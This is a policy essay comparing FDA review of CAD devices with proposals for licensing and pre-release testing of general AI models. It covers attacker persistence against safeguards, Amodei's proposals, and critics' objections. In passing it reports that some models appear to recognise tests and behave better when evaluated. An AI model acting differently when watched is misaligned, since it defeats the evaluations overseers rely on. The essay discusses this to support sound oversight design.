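Everyone in a CAD study wants the software to work, so its average performance with typical users is a fair measure. But some users of a general AI model want its safeguards to fail. Suppose the safeguards block 99.9% of attempts to get instructions for a weapon. That accuracy would be extraordinary in a mammography program, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and may need only one success to get the instructions.

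To test for misuse, an evaluator needs unusually skilled and persistent testers rather than typical users, and should report the best result that any of them achieved as well as the average. A CAD label's list of likely failures helps clinicians watch for them, but a similar list for a model's safeguards would help attackers. An evaluator can publish how often the safeguards failed and share the successful attack methods only with people who need them to repair or check the safeguards.

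The people at risk are different too. If CAD misses a cancer, it harms a woman it was supposed to help, so FDA can weigh benefits and risks for the same group of patients. An attack planned with an AI model may harm people who have never used one. A hospital has good reason to avoid software that harms its own patients, but a company choosing a coding model gains little by paying extra for one that is harder to misuse against strangers. The case for an outside check is therefore stronger for general AI than for CAD.

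The case for testing before release is stronger for AI models than for CAD devices. Suppose a CAD fault harms one in every 1,000 of the million women whose mammograms are read with it over several years. A good registry might reveal the fault after the first few hundred of those 1,000 women are harmed. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people has the same expected number of victims. But surveillance after release would most likely record nothing, and if the attack did happen, the warning would come too late to prevent the deaths.

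### Before release, during the test and after a download

A CAD program cannot harm a patient while it is still on its maker's computers. An AI model can do harm before release, because its developer already uses it to write code and do research, and a thief could copy it. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with failed drugs, which sit on a shelf and which few people would want to steal. An unreleased model can also affect the outside world through what it discovers. According to VandeHei and Allen's Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that unreleased Claude models, which no customer had used, had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it still alarmed cryptographers.

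First sale is a sensible deadline for reviewing a mammography program, but it may be too late for the most capable AI models. Drug regulation is a better guide to timing than CAD regulation, because a company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people in the United States, long before it applies to sell it. A similar rule for AI could require developers to have a new model reviewed before they give it broad access to their own systems.

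Some general AI models also show signs of recognising a test, as OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. CAD software does not recognise tests, but radiologists do, and they read mammograms differently in a laboratory study than in the clinic. Checking test results against ordinary use is therefore even more important. Rost argues that openness alone will not solve the problem, because even full access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and training logs does not show whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

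How well the comparison holds after release depends on who runs the model. A developer that runs it on its own computers can withdraw it from every user within hours, which is much easier than recalling a medical device. If people can download the weights, the developer can't recall them. Users can also retrain the model or connect it to new tools, and Carpenter and Ezell note that such changes make it hard for a regulator to define what counts as a new product. FDA's change control plans assume that one company controls every update, so they are of little use for downloadable models.

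### Proposals for approval before release

Some people in the AI industry have supported licensing for years. AI Now quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence away. Altman also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) develops a scheme of this kind, in which a company could not legally market a frontier model, or in some cases develop one, until a regulator had approved it on the basis of experiments. The report cites FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as agencies that use this approach successfully.

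*Safe before sale*, a 2023 report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, credits FDA's powers and culture with helping to identify and reduce risks throughout a product's life, "from pre-design through to post-market monitoring" (AI Now reproduces the passage). The CAD record supports this for the early stages, when FDA commented on study plans and inspected trial sites, but gives much less support for the later ones.

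AI Now neither supports nor opposes a new agency, and it calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It argues that FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the general models they are built on, and that the regulation of risks to the whole financial system may be a better guide for those models. But it says approval before sale may be the most powerful stage of regulation, because companies then have the strongest reason to comply. Once a product is on the market, the regulator's influence drops sharply. Cytyc's decision to repeat its entire trial fits this argument. So does a study cited by Carpenter and Ezell, which found that five years after FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further. A regulator that lets an AI developer release a model before finishing its tests should expect similar trouble getting the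 rest done.

AI Now also wants regulators to ask for evidence that AI products work, because nobody can weigh risks against unmeasured benefits. For example, the false marks made by mammography CAD would have been easier to accept if it had helped American radiologists find more cancers.

Carpenter and Ezell ask what conditions must hold for approval to work at all. They draw these conditions mainly from drug regulation, but CAD meets them fairly well.

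| Condition | CAD devices | General AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can define the product | One program with a stated use | Other people can retrain the model or give it new tools |
| The regulator knows who the makers are | Makers apply by name | The main developers are well known, but cheaper training could add many small ones |
| Tests can measure the risks | Misses and false alarms on cases with known answers | Some risks have no agreed measure, and a model may behave better in tests |
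| The regulator can see the testing | FDA reviews study plans and can inspect records | Developers share little and may not document all their tests |
| Companies cannot easily hide development | Hospitals have little reason to buy unauthorised software | Large training runs need data centres, which others can notice, but later changes are easier to hide |

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for frontier AI. Drug regulation itself helped create some of these conditions, for instance by making companies register the drugs they were studying. A law could similarly require AI developers to report large training runs. But oversight also needs staff. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and AI has no oversight workforce of similar size.

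A drug company has reason to cooperate with FDA because its future profits depend on the agency's opinion of its next product. This incentive may be even stronger for AI developers, who release new models far more often and so would soon need the regulator's approval again.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses aircraft as his main comparison and proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up these other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release, but only over these four risks, and with protection against political favouritism. This limit partly addresses the problem of open-ended uses, since the regulator would not have to decide whether a model was good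 for every use.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. VandeHei and Allen report that the plan would let the government block training as well as releases. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The plan therefore covers the period before release, which FDA's review of CAD mostly left to the makers. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

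### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that its rules would serve the large companies they were supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the approach fails for the many small custom models that businesses use, VandeHei and Allen report. In a September interview, Sacks had said that safety was up to the developers and that worry about AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson make a broader case against licensing, calling such proposals a "recipe for technological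 stagnation" that would endanger America's lead in computing.

Sacks is right that a fixed cost hurts small companies more. A threshold like the one in Amodei's June proposal would spare most small custom models. But VandeHei and Allen also report that AI safety advocates worry about small models precisely because people can download them and remove their safeguards. A high threshold would let some dangerous models escape testing, but lowering it would make Sacks's objection much stronger. A regulator could reduce this conflict by exempting custom models whose makers made only small changes to a tested model, and by charging small companies less for the tests.

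The accusation of self-interest also comes from people who want stricter rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that competition and asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei answered in November that only a law can ensure that every company complies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go beyond a federal law on frontier AI, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they have complied with that law.

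Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine details such as who would choose the testers and what they would charge, but it doesn't make the plan wrong. Congress has not acted on it. By early December, VandeHei and Allen could cite no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the laboratories signed at the White House in September. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

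### What approval cost the makers of CAD

The CAD record contains some good evidence for opponents of approval. NeoPath nearly ran out of cash at least twice while developing AutoPap, according to In Vivo. It had no revenue in 1994 or 1995 and lost almost $27 million over the two years. Cytyc lost $5.9 million in 1995 on revenue of $4.2 million, after having to restart its trials. Approval was not the only cause of these losses. In Vivo describes technology as the biggest obstacle until then, because computers had difficulty with overlapping cells, and the companies would have had to spend money on that problem anyway.

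Investors were also willing to pay for the chance of approval. Within about four months before or after FDA's decisions, each of the three Pap smear companies raised at least three times its latest annual loss by selling stock. Small companies could therefore survive the process, though Cytyc and NeoPath only barely did. The first company in a field also did work that helped its rivals. Ernest Knesel, who ran a competing business at Roche, told In Vivo that Cytyc had paved the way for Roche with both FDA and customers. The pioneer paid most and later companies had an easier time, which is the opposite of what Sacks fears. For general AI, the pioneers are also the richest companies, so having them pay to develop the first tests would be fairer than it was for CAD.

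How much harm a delay does depends on the product. ThinPrep came to market almost three years after an advisory panel first recommended it, and women missed whatever benefit it would have brought in that time. Approval of the ImageChecker took about six months, and a longer review that required better evidence might have saved much of the money later spent on mammography CAD. Testing is necessary because nobody can know beforehand which kind of product is waiting for approval.

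A delay as long as AutoPap's 23 months would be far more serious for a general AI model, because the developer might have several newer models before it could sell the first. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter, and it restricts using a model to build its successor, not selling the model. But even a short delay would hold back useful work, and the loss would be greatest for the models that help people most.

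Changing rules do a different kind of damage by giving companies a reason to sell what they can prove instead of what would help most. They helped push NeoPath to claim only quality control at first, which was easier to get approved but less useful to laboratories that wanted automation to save money. Edward Kaufman, medical director of a large laboratory company, told In Vivo that the new devices, as approved, could only supplement existing work, "so there is an added cost". NeoPath's later 25% archiving rate and the cut-down American products that Harrison.ai described had a similar cause.

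Narrow claims at least limited how people used CAD devices, since a machine for choosing slides to reread could do little else. A general AI model keeps all its abilities, however narrow its approved claim. A developer that obtained approval for "help with office work" would still be selling a model that might write malicious software. Approving a narrow claim would therefore protect the public less than it does with CAD, but the developer could still advertise the approval.

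### Regulating only particular uses

Governments could avoid many of these difficulties by reviewing the products that companies build from general models rather than the models themselves. FDA already does this, and it reviewed DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which is built on a foundation model, in this way. Reviewing a specific product restores most of what made CAD testable: a stated use, a defined group of patients, a reference standard and a clinician who reads the result.

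Reviewing the finished product also catches problems that a test of its parts would miss. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. Its makers had reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking whether it suited the new one. Similarly, a language model that is safe in one product may be dangerous in another that gives it different tools or less supervision.

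By Mesko's count, the FDA had still authorised no generative AI device in September 2026. Caution is reasonable, because a program that writes free text can be wrong in far more ways than one that marks a spot on an image. But people already ask general chatbots about their symptoms. A device's intended use depends largely on what its maker says it is for, so a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can usually avoid FDA review, while one that sells a chatbot to diagnose rashes cannot, even if it has tested its product much more carefully. This rule gives developers a reason to avoid making medical claims, but it gives them no reason to stop people from using their chatbots for medical advice.

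Kim argues that FDA's review of medical AI has serious faults even where it applies. FDA authorised 18 AI-enabled devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024, mostly through 510(k), which compares a new device with an older one. Kim thinks this comparison makes little sense for systems that learn statistical patterns from data. Kim also objects that FDA is moving from assessing devices before sale to assessing them afterwards, although its record of monitoring them is poor. To address these faults, Kim considers regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new FDA centre for it.

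The criticism of 510(k) is too sweeping for CAD because CAD devices are subject to special controls. The objection to relying on later monitoring is stronger. Regulation by use is therefore only as good as the tests for each use, and a weak reviewer in one field could let through products that a stricter one would reject.

Amodei and AI Now disagree about where to be strict. AI Now thinks FDA's approach works best for applications, while Amodei wants firm rules for the general model and worries more that agencies such as FDA will slow its medical benefits. A drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, and Amodei wants regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments once the simulations prove reliable. The CAD record is a reason to be careful about this, because the ImageChecker's results on earlier films were also a kind of substitute evidence, and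 they did not predict what radiologists would do with the marks.

Regulating finished products and testing general models address different harms, so a government could do both. A medical regulator can find out whether a chatbot gives good advice about chest pain. But no company will apply for permission to sell a model for building biological weapons, and a regulator of finished products would not see a model that its developer uses only internally, so someone has to test the general model for those dangers.

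Reviewers of individual products also need information about the underlying model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies building on someone else's model often lack the expertise, money and access to test it as thoroughly as its developer could. AI Now therefore wants developers to at least document their general models, including the training data. A company that builds chest X-ray software can collect its own test images, but it can't be sure the model wasn't trained on them unless the developer tells it what was in the training data.
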